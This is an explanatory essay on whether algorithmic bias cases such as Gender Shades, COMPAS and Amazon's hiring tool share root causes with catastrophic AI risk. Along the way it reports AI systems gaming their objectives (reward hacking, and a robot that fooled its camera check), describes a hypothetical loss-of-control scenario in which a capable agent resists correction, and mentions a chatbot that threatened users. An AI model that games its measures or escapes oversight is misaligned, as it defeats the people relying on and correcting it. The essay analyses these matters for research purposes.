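# Do biased classifiers and catastrophic AI risk share root causes?

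## What is the claim that biased classifiers and AI catastrophe share root causes?

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have documented many cases in which automated systems treated some groups of people worse than others in hospitals, courts, welfare offices and hiring. Over the same period, other researchers have warned that much more powerful AI systems could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. The shared-cause argument holds that both problems come from the same conditions: developers optimize a system for a proxy instead of the real goal, they deploy it in a form that outsiders cannot inspect, and nobody holds the organizations that run it accountable for the results. If so, a biased hospital algorithm is evidence about the dangers of far more capable machines. Critics reply that the two problems differ in how the harm comes about, how much is at stake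 and what would help.

### Terms and research communities

A classifier is a model that sorts people or things into categories or scores them, such as a program that scores loan applicants, and takes no actions of its own. A bias case is a documented instance in which an automated system treated one group worse than another without good reason. Many bias cases involve a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. For example, a hospital might use patients' past spending to judge how ill they are. An agent, unlike a classifier, pursues a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

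Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, mentions two ways misalignment can enter during development. In reward hacking, a system scores well on its training or test measure by means its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, a system carries a goal that worked in training into situations where it no longer fits. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Extinction is the extreme case, although the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, also counts an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity as "existential". The subject has moved well beyond specialists. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how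 AI could kill us all* reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI kills off humanity within a decade.

Separate research communities study bias and catastrophic AI risk. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic fairness and the social study of technology, and it concentrates on systems already in use. AI safety began with philosophers who worried about machines more intelligent than people, and later became a technical field that studies problems such as reward hacking and human oversight of systems too complex to check. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Their labels are based on keywords, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had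 used vocabulary from both fields, so the communities overlap more than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also describe an intellectual difference, in that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to institutions that encode old inequities and apply them at scale. The two communities may therefore name different root causes for the same failure.

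### The argument as Brauner and Chan made it

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan set out the shared-cause argument for general readers in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME magazine in August 2023. Both were doctoral researchers at the time, Brauner at the University of Oxford and Chan at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Three months earlier, they had helped write a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and had helped collect signatures from more than a hundred AI professors, other scholars and some AI executives. The objection they heard most often was that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now.

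That objection has a long history in AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller call it the distraction argument. It holds that money, talent and attention are finite, so devoting them to improbable future disasters takes them away from people whom existing systems are hurting, many of them from marginalized groups. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes the argument forcefully, presenting wrongful arrests, surveillance and routine discrimination in housing as the real threat and extinction as an imagined one.

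One could answer the distraction argument without discussing causes. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three online experiments in which political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They showed some of the more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and showed others texts about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fear of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about bias and job losses. This is decent evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show what happens to research budgets and legislators' time, where critics see most of the damage.

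Brauner and Chan argued that the choice between present and future harms is false because both have "a common core", and they named two root causes.

One proposed technical cause of both problems is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave exactly as intended. Proponents cite an algorithm that a health system meant to allocate care by need. It used the cost of care as a proxy for need, and because less money had historically been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. They add that in many similar cases, the company did not want to build anything harmful. State-of-the-art systems require vast amounts of data and pick up the biases in it.

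The other root cause is competitive pressure together with limited accountability. Organizations often have a strong economic incentive to deploy AI without enough safety checks. Microsoft, on their account, rushed to release its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax administration replaced human judgment with AI-generated risk profiles to improve efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Limited accountability might explain both cases, but competition cannot explain the Dutch one, because a tax authority has no competitors. The Bing case is also not an example of bias, since the chatbot's misconduct did not single out a group.

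Brauner and Chan extrapolate from these cases to future systems. They write that many experts believe such systems may outmatch people at persuasion, planning and inventing new technology, the kind of abilities that gave humans control over other species. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, expected this within five to twenty years. Competition pushes organizations to replace expensive human labor with AI, cut safety testing, choose general systems over narrow ones that might be easier to control, and give those systems more freedom to act. As a result, AI could come to run much of a society's production, management and military force. If nobody has worked out how to make systems behave as intended by then, powerful systems with goals at odds with humanity's could marginalize people or wipe them out.

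One root cause, the design problem, explains why a system would have the wrong goal. The other, competition and limited accountability, explains why people would hand power to such a system anyway. The extinction scenario also requires superhuman ability, which is forecast from trends in computing power, data and algorithms. Cases of bias are not evidence for or against that forecast.

Brauner and Chan propose four interventions: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, human oversight of critical decisions (with what amounts to a ban on very risky uses such as lethal autonomous weapons), and a shift of funding from making AI smarter toward making it safer and studying its social effects. They concede that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk, and say they don't want to erase the differences in perspective.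 They conclude that common root causes give the two communities much room to cooperate, which is a modest claim compared with the phrase "common core."

### The argument as premises

Set out in steps, and with some tightening, the argument runs like this.

1. In documented bias cases, developers optimized a system for a proxy that came apart from the real goal (proxy optimization); outsiders, and sometimes the developers, could not tell how the system reached its outputs (opaque deployment); and the organization in charge had no effective duty to explain decisions, correct them or bear the cost of harm (weak accountability).
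2. These conditions were root causes. Had someone removed them, the harm and others like it would not have happened.
3. The same conditions hold where companies develop advanced AI, and they lie on a path to catastrophe.
4. The conditions do not disappear as systems become more capable.
5. Therefore bias cases are evidence about catastrophic risk.
6. Therefore measures that remove these conditions reduce both kinds of harm.

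The tightened claim replaces "We do not know how to make systems behave as intended" with proxy optimization because the first phrase covers almost any malfunction, and every failure would share a cause that broad. Proxy optimization is a narrower fault that one can look for in a particular system. Competition is no longer a separate cause but one of several motives, along with the wish to save money or time, that cause harm where accountability is weak.

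Opacity is an addition to Brauner and Chan's list of root causes, but their call for independent audits and more transparent systems assumes that outsiders currently cannot see enough. Roytburg and Miller observe that ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability (the attempt to read a model's internal workings) are both trying to deal with opaque models.

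Statements 5 and 6 are separate conclusions, and Brauner and Chan argue much more strongly for the practical one than for the evidential one. A person can accept that audits would reduce both harms and still deny that a biased welfare system is any reason to expect a catastrophe. Similarly, seat belts and airbags help in many kinds of crash, but nobody uses the occurrence of one kind to estimate the probability of another.

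### Weak, middle and strong versions

People mean different things when they say that biased classifiers and AI catastrophe share root causes, and much of the disagreement comes from critics attacking one version of the claim while supporters defend another.

The weak version of the claim is that some of the causes overlap. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, come close to this. They list competitive pressures, limited accountability and the control problem (the difficulty of keeping a powerful system under human direction) among the root causes of algorithmic harm that both communities want to address, but they insist that real disagreements remain. Their list reports what researchers care about, so it shows that researchers agree on these causes but cannot by itself show that they are right.

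The middle version of the claim is that work on the shared causes helps with both problems. Stephen Casper, replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argued that technical tools and legal precedents from today's applications would carry over to higher-stakes ones. Brauner and Chan's conclusion about cooperation is also an example of this version.

The strong version of the claim is that biased classifiers and AI catastrophe are the same problem at different scales. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini took this position in *AI’s future worries us. So does AI’s present* (The Boston Globe, 2023). They wrote that the same structural factors that could make AI a threat to civilization also underlie discrimination, surveillance and misinformation, and that where others see two areas of inquiry, "we see one". They think the basic problem is that corporations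 have an incentive to build AI that serves their own interests, or those of their political stakeholders, over everyone else's.

Brian Christian, who wrote a book on the alignment problem, defends a strong version of the claim but identifies a different shared problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, a podcast interview from early 2021, he said that fairness research and technical safety research were "part of the same project" of getting machine-learning systems to do what we want. He thinks this applies to both the six-parameter formulas behind parole recommendations and language models with a hundred billion parameters. He interviewed about a hundred people for the book, and when he raised the idea, roughly half agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, agreed. Christian's impression is that opinion has since moved toward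 his view, though he admits he is not a neutral judge.

So even the strong version has a corporate form and a technical form, and solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. If engineers found a perfect method for making a system do what its owner wants, the technical problem Christian describes would be largely solved. But the corporate problem Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe might get worse, because a corporation could use the system to pursue its own interests more effectively.

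The strong version implies the others, but they don't imply it. Two problems may share a cause, as the weak version says, even if one of them has so many other sufficient causes that removing the shared one would hardly change its likelihood. A single remedy that works on discrimination but fails on a capable agent would be evidence against the strong version without refuting the weak one.

Some similar ideas make no claim about common causes. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes a slow-moving catastrophe in which present harms to trust, institutions and equality accumulate and worsen, much as climate change does. Present harms are an early stage of that catastrophe, so the link is cause and effect. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), by the same two philosophers who wrote the newspaper article, argues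 that "AI safety" should mean all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias. This is a proposal about how to define a field. One could accept it and still think that the harms the field covers have nothing in common except that AI does them, just as medicine covers both fractures and influenza.

### The difference reply

Opponents of the claim argue that the two problems involve different kinds of system. A classifier does harm when people act on a faulty score, but the feared catastrophe requires a system that plans, acts and perhaps resists correction, so faulty scores are weak evidence of how such a system would behave. Opponents also argue that victims of a biased system can in principle appeal, win compensation and force its owner to withdraw it, but extinction is irreversible, so the trial and error that eventually corrects discrimination is no guide to preventing extinction.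 On their view, better data, fairness tests and rights of appeal would not stop a capable system with the wrong goal, and research on controlling such systems does nothing for a family that has lost its benefits.

Ethics and safety researchers give this reply for different reasons. Bristow and colleagues think the two communities disagree most deeply about how likely an AI system is to escape control. Safety researchers generally think that autonomous agents beyond anyone's control will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing, while many in AI ethics consider the chance negligible or the outcome impossible for the foreseeable future. These ethics researchers tend to reject premise 3 because they see no path to catastrophe that a shared cause could be part of. A safety researcher can accept that such a path exists and still object to premise 2 or 4, arguing that what went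 wrong in a welfare office or hospital is a different fault that is easier to fix.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It allows that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. This position is about priorities and could hold even if every premise above were true. *The Other AIs*, from the commentary newsletter The Contrarian, is more critical. It calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink" because the more people discuss what the technology might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do today. If that is right, talk of catastrophe worsens one of the supposed shared causes.

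People can also believe that old and new risks are continuous without becoming more afraid. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, accepts that new risks usually look much more like old ones than people acknowledge. It concludes that plausible interventions are more readily available and less sweeping than those who predict catastrophe suppose. A shared cause can be a reason to take catastrophe more seriously or to treat it as a familiar kind of engineering and management failure, depending on what the cause does in a more capable system.

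### When a bias case counts as evidence

A case of classifier bias supports the shared-cause argument only if the supposed cause was present and removing it would have prevented the harm. The same cause must also be able to lead to catastrophe and must persist as systems grow more capable.

To show that a proposed root cause was present, an investigator has to find out what quantity the developers optimized, who could inspect the system, and who had the duty to answer complaints. Companies often keep these details private, so a critic may infer from skewed results alone that the developers optimized a bad proxy. But skewed results can have other causes, including too little data on one group, staff who misread the output, or a real difference between groups in what the system measures.

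The requirement about prevention separates a root cause from a condition that was merely present. Nearly every large organization is opaque in some respect, so opacity will be present in almost any failure or success. A crash that Christian discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview shows how hard it can be to identify the root cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. As Christian understood it, the training data contained no jaywalkers. The recognition software kept switching between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" and recalculated her path from scratch each time. Uber had also cut the safety staff in each car from two people to one and had overridden the car's built-in automatic braking.

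Christian sees the crash as connecting fairness and safety, because jaywalkers missing from driving data and dark-skinned faces missing from photo collections are the same defect. The comparison is fair as a point about data, but a second safety driver or the factory brakes might have prevented the death even with the same data. Anyone who cites the crash as evidence has to say which of these conditions, if fixed, would have prevented it, and whether the same fix would have prevented other accidents. None of these conditions is a bad proxy, which is the central cause in the shared-cause argument.

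The condition about a path requires a story with definite steps, at least one of which involves the cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarize the usual story about loss of control. As AI systems become more capable, they acquire more agency, which is roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions toward a distant goal without human supervision. Their goals are then likely to conflict with human flourishing, partly because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Examples of misspecified rewards in today's systems illustrate the danger. In such a story, proxy optimization can explain how a system gets the wrong goal, opacity can explain why its overseers fail to notice, and weak accountability can explain why the company deploys it anyway.

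Jeff Alstott, also at RAND, worries about a different route to catastrophe, in which bad actors use technical knowledge to bring back smallpox. An AI system that helped them would be doing exactly what its users asked, so proxy optimization would play no role, though weak accountability at the company that supplied the system still might. A bias case can therefore be relevant to one route to catastrophe but not another.

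Persistence is the hardest condition to establish because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Some faults shrink as models improve. A face-recognition program that fails on dark-skinned women because its developers collected too few photographs of them may work once they collect more. But greater capability does not fix a wrong target, at least in theory, because a more capable system reaches that target more completely. Christian mentions a robot at OpenAI that was supposed to move an object to a certain point in space but moved it so that it only looked right from the camera's angle. He considered this ordinary misspecification, since nobody had given the robot examples that distinguished the two outcomes. Unlike a classifier, the robot acted, but there was still a gap between measure and goal. One robot cannot establish a trend, but it is the right sort of evidence because it shows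 the same cause in a different type of system.

### Common cause and analogy

Much of the literature mixes two kinds of argument that have different strengths. In an argument from analogy, someone infers that two things that are alike in known respects are probably alike in another. The argument is only as strong as the likeness, so pointing out differences weakens it. In an argument from a common cause, someone uses one effect to learn about its cause, then uses the cause to predict another effect, which need not resemble the first.

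Suppose the lights flicker in a cottage, and the owner learns that the electrician used undersized cable. The same electrician wired the local hospital, so she has reason to worry about a fire there, even though the buildings and the problems are very different. The hospital's much larger size doesn't weaken this inference, but she would lose her reason to worry if she learned that a different firm had wired the hospital.

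Evidence that the causes differ, or that a shared cause stops operating somewhere between small systems and large ones, would weaken the shared-cause argument. The difference in scale between a refused loan and extinction does not refute it, though that difference would be a fairly good objection to an argument from analogy.

However, the cottage owner has the advantage of knowing that one electrician did both jobs. The Dutch tax administration does not build frontier AI models, and neither does the American health system in Brauner and Chan's example. The problems in these cases and at AI laboratories could still have the same kind of cause, a widespread habit among people who build and deploy automated systems. But a single case is weaker evidence of a widespread habit than a single bad cable is of a bad electrician.

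Two problems can fit the same description and still have different causes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christian called climate change an alignment problem, because societies pursue profit or output, which track what people care about only up to a point. When his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, called this an analogy, Christian answered that it was perhaps "more than analogous". Wiblin then pointed out that people have long known that profit is the wrong target. The problem persists because some groups gain from it and win the political fight, which better knowledge of the mismatch would not settle. Christian granted the point. "They optimized the wrong measure" describes both AI misalignment and climate change, but the first results from ignorance and the second from conflicting interests, so they call for different cures. The same doubt can arise about any bias case, because a company may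 not have noticed that its proxy was bad, or may have noticed and found it profitable.

Bias cases can also introduce readers to catastrophic risk, a use that depends on neither pattern. Christian put them at the start of his book as what he called an "intuition pump", to lead readers from harms that have happened to harms that might. This may be good teaching, but making readers more worried doesn't show that the causes are the same.

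### A worked example with invented numbers

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much one bias case should change a reasonable person's estimate of catastrophic risk. All the numbers below are invented to show the structure of the inference, and none is an estimate of the actual risk. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, warns that borrowing the rigor of mathematics for arguments about the future can mask ignorance, as quoting these percentages as a forecast would.

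Let H be the hypothesis that developers often deploy systems aimed at the wrong target without noticing. Before looking at any case, someone gives H a probability of 0.5. If H is true, the chance of seeing a bias case like the one in question is 0.8. If H is false, the chance is 0.3, because even a careful industry makes mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives:

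P(H given the case) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.10 if H is true and 0.04 if it is false. Before the case, the overall probability was 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 7%. Afterwards it is 0.73 × 0.10 + 0.27 × 0.04, or about 8.4%. The case shifted opinion about developers considerably but raised the estimated probability of catastrophe by only about 1.4 percentage points.

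The increase is small because the case affects the estimate only through H, and H accounts for only part of the risk. Even complete certainty about H would bring the figure no higher than 10%. The gap between 0.10 and 0.04 has to be supported by something other than bias cases, such as theory or experiments on more capable systems. If the probability of catastrophe were 0.07 whether or not H held, the case would still raise the probability of H to 0.73, but the estimate of catastrophe would not change. The reply that the mechanisms differ bears on this gap, since someone who thinks that faults in classifiers are irrelevant to powerful agents is in effect saying that the two probabilities are close together. The point about stakes concerns how much a given probability should matter, not how high it is.

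The calculation also assumes that the case bears on catastrophe only through H, so someone who already knew whether H was true would learn nothing more about catastrophe from the details of the case. This assumption may not hold. A scandal can lead to strict new laws that lower the risk, in which case it changes the actual risk as well as the estimate. Or people might discover that managers knew of the fault for years and hid it, which is evidence of weak accountability, a separate cause that could lead to catastrophe in a different way. A fuller calculation would need a hypothesis for each cause and would have to account for how likely the causes are to occur together.

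A second famous case is weaker evidence for H than an independent case would be, because the famous cases aren't a random sample. Journalists and researchers looked for failures among a very large number of automated systems, and the worst ones became famous. With so many systems to search, somebody would probably have found another scandal even if most developers were careful. If a second case were independent of the first and equally strong evidence, the probability of H would rise to about 0.88 and the probability of catastrophe to about 9.3%. Suppose instead that the chance of finding a second notorious case is 0.95 if H is true and 0.85 if it is false.

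| Evidence | Probability of H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No case | 0.50 | 7.0% |
| One case | 0.73 | 8.4% |
| Two independent, equally telling cases | 0.88 | 9.3% |
| One case, plus a second picked for its notoriety | 0.75 | 8.5% |

*All figures invented for illustration.*

The second notorious case adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of H. If the first case also came to attention because it was shocking, the same discount applies, and the figures of 0.8 and 0.3 overstate its support for H. We would learn more about H from audits of twenty randomly chosen deployed systems, with every result published even when nothing was wrong, than from a much longer list of scandals.

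## What went wrong in the best-known bias cases?

Arguments about AI often cite three bias cases: commercial face software that misjudged the sex of dark-skinned women, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and a hiring tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Each went wrong in a different way, though writers often list them as examples of one problem. The face software probably learned from too few pictures of dark-skinned women. The reoffending score could not meet two reasonable standards of fairness at once. The hiring tool learned to copy the company's past hiring decisions. Only the hiring tool was clearly aimed at the wrong target, so the three cases support the argument for shared root causes less than their number suggests.

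### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. This task is narrower than face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person.

Buolamwini and Gebru had to build their own test because the existing collections of photographs were unbalanced. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of a US government benchmark and 86.2% of another popular one. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the government benchmark. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which gave them a wide range of skin colors and many women. A dermatologist decided which of six standard skin types each face belonged to, and the researchers grouped the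 types into "lighter" and "darker." They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017.

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the products were right between 88% and 94% of the time, which a company could have presented as good enough to sell. The error rates people usually quote, 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, are the worst results for each group and come from different companies. The gap within IBM's product was slightly larger, at 34.7% against 0.3%.

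Bad photographs could have produced the same pattern, since portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were about as good as the European ones and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there, and the only people Microsoft's product misclassified were darker-skinned women.

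None of the companies disclosed their training data, so the usual diagnosis, that it included too few pictures of dark-skinned women, is an inference. It is plausible because the collections researchers commonly used included few such women. Buolamwini and Gebru also suggest that skin color may not be the whole explanation, and that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, which would still be a gap in the data.

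The best evidence about the cause comes from a repeat of the test in August 2018, reported in *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-classified and worst-classified groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

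Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the original audit had covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, about as many as the other three companies' products had a year earlier. This suggests that public embarrassment did more than general progress in the field to reduce the other three companies' errors, although the comparison is rough without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos.

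Two companies nearly eliminated the fault in a few months, so it was not a fundamental one. They had the skill to fix it but had either not looked for it or not cared. That may reflect badly on the companies, but it is poor evidence that developers don't know how to make systems behave as intended.

The companies may have optimized average accuracy, which a defender of the shared-cause argument could call a bad proxy for accuracy on everyone. On a benchmark where darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the faces, cutting their error rate by 30 points raises the overall score by little more than one point, so a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the change. That target neglects part of the goal but doesn't conflict with it. When the companies improved their results for darker-skinned women, overall error on the parliamentary portraits also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. In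 the proxy failures that worry safety researchers, by contrast, pushing harder on the measure eventually moves the system away from the goal.

More capable systems therefore tend to have less of this fault, though a bigger model trained on the same lopsided photographs might not improve much. The shared-cause argument depends on a cause that persists as systems become more capable, and this one mostly went away.

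### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS, a commercial tool sold by a company then called Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compared scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with what defendants later did. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and it had two years of records for 7,214 people.

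Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. The tool made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving a low score to 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures support this: 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended. Both sides had their numbers right, but they measured different things. ProPublica looked at people who did not reoffend and counted how many had been labeled higher-risk, while Northpointe looked at people labeled higher-risk and counted how many reoffended.

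Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two answers are bound to differ. She used an identity that holds for any method of sorting people into higher and lower risk:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The symbols stand for four proportions within a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend.
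- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who have a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a higher-risk label.

Northpointe's standard of fairness requires the same positive predictive value for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's requires the same false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. In the Broward County data, the base rate of recidivism was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

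Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups, and each group has 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.51, 510 people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags 65% of them, or about 332. Only 60% of the people it flags reoffend, so it also wrongly flags about 221 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, or 45%. In the group with a base rate of 0.39, it correctly flags about 254 of the 390 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 169 of the other 610 people, or 28%.

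The groups in this calculation differ only in how many of their members reoffend. The actual figure for white defendants was 23% rather than 28%, mainly because COMPAS missed more white reoffenders than it does in the example.

Adjusting the tool can move the unfairness elsewhere. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, while keeping the label's meaning the same for both groups, would require the tool to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Setting a different cutoff for each group could equalize both kinds of error, but the same label would then mean different things for Black and white defendants. She thinks this may be the best choice in some cases. Choosing between these options requires a value judgment that optimization cannot replace.

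A better predictor would make the problem smaller. If PPV rose to 0.9 and FNR fell to 0.1 for both groups, the false positive rates would be about 10% and 6%, and far fewer people would be wrongly labeled. The higher rate would still be about 1.6 times the lower one, because the ratio depends only on the base rates. Both standards can be met only when the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and nobody can perfectly predict what a person will do over the next two years. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who makes the prediction without a computer.

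The disparity can still do harm. Chouldechova also calculated its effect when a higher-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in punishment between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added twelve months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

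The conflict between the two fairness standards limits what the COMPAS case can show about root causes. ProPublica reported that Northpointe kept its exact calculations secret. One can object to that secrecy on other grounds, but publishing the calculations would not have made the standards compatible, and a more accountable owner could not have satisfied both either. Whether COMPAS is a bias case at all depends on which standard one accepts.

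COMPAS may also have a second fault, which would better support the shared-cause argument. Both sides counted arrests because nobody has a record of every crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders, then some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing rather than behavior. In that case arrest is a bad proxy for crime, and even a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would reproduce the bias in policing. How much of the difference comes from policing is unknown and cannot be determined from arrest records alone.

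*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had put together their two-year dataset, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates that made the story famous, but it does affect PPV, and the base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high. The conflict between the standards requires only that the base rates differ.

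### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014, Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people who knew about it. Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

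By 2015, Amazon had realized that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs favored men. Résumés got lower ratings if they included the word "women's," as in the name of a women's chess club, or if the applicant had graduated from one of two women's colleges. Ordinary programming skills made little difference because nearly every applicant listed them, but verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured," raised the rating. The engineers edited the programs to ignore the offending terms, but they could not rule out that the models would sort people by sex in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

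Amazon's tool, like the systems in Gender Shades, learned from data in which women, or some women, were scarce, but more data of the same kind would not have helped Amazon, because another ten years of its résumés would have contained the same preferences. Amazon wanted to find good engineers and used resemblance to past successful applicants as a proxy, much as the hospital algorithm that Brauner and Chan cite used spending as a proxy for illness. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that a tool that searches for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

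Greater capability would probably make such a fault worse. An engineer can stop a crude model from using the word "women's" by deleting it, but a more capable model could infer an applicant's sex from hobbies, career breaks or writing style, and could reproduce the old preferences even after engineers had removed every obvious clue. This fault is the clearest example in the three cases of what the shared-cause argument describes.

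Amazon's recruiting tool is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Dastin does not say what the models were trained to predict, so the claim that they imitated past hiring is partly an inference from the results. His sources told him that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and that Amazon ended the project because the results were almost random. A faithful imitation of Amazon's recruiters would have recommended mostly qualified men. The tool seems to have had a bad target and to have predicted it poorly.

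It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon told Reuters that recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Amazon's experience is good evidence that a capable company can easily choose a bad target. It gives less support to the hypothesis in the previous section's worked example, that developers often deploy systems aimed at the wrong target without noticing, because Amazon found the problem itself within about a year and eventually gave up the project.

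### Did these systems work at all?

Some researchers think that debates about targets and fairness skip the question of whether a system works at all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many harmful AI systems do not work, and that critics as well as salespeople tend to assume that they do. In Michigan, the MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, a failure that resembles the Dutch benefits scandal. New York's transit authority ran a trial of face recognition with a reported error rate of 100% and continued the program. Idaho set limits on assistance for people with developmental disabilities using a formula whose builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense.

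Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them into four kinds of failure. Some systems are built for an impossible task, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Some are badly engineered, with poor data, too little testing or missing safety features. Others work in the laboratory but fail when conditions change or people use them in unexpected ways. The rest come with false or misleading claims about what they can do. Amazon, for example, promoted its face-recognition product to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%. When a test at the default setting falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, the company replied that police should use 95% or 99%, advice it had buried in manuals.

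The collection is a good guide to how AI products fail. It cannot support the researchers' broader conclusion that the market is full of dysfunctional products, because they included only cases in which the technology had failed and people had reported harm.

All three famous cases fit this diagnosis to some degree. Software that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women does not work for that group. COMPAS was not very accurate either. ProPublica found that it ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and that only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so. The results from Amazon's tool were close to random.

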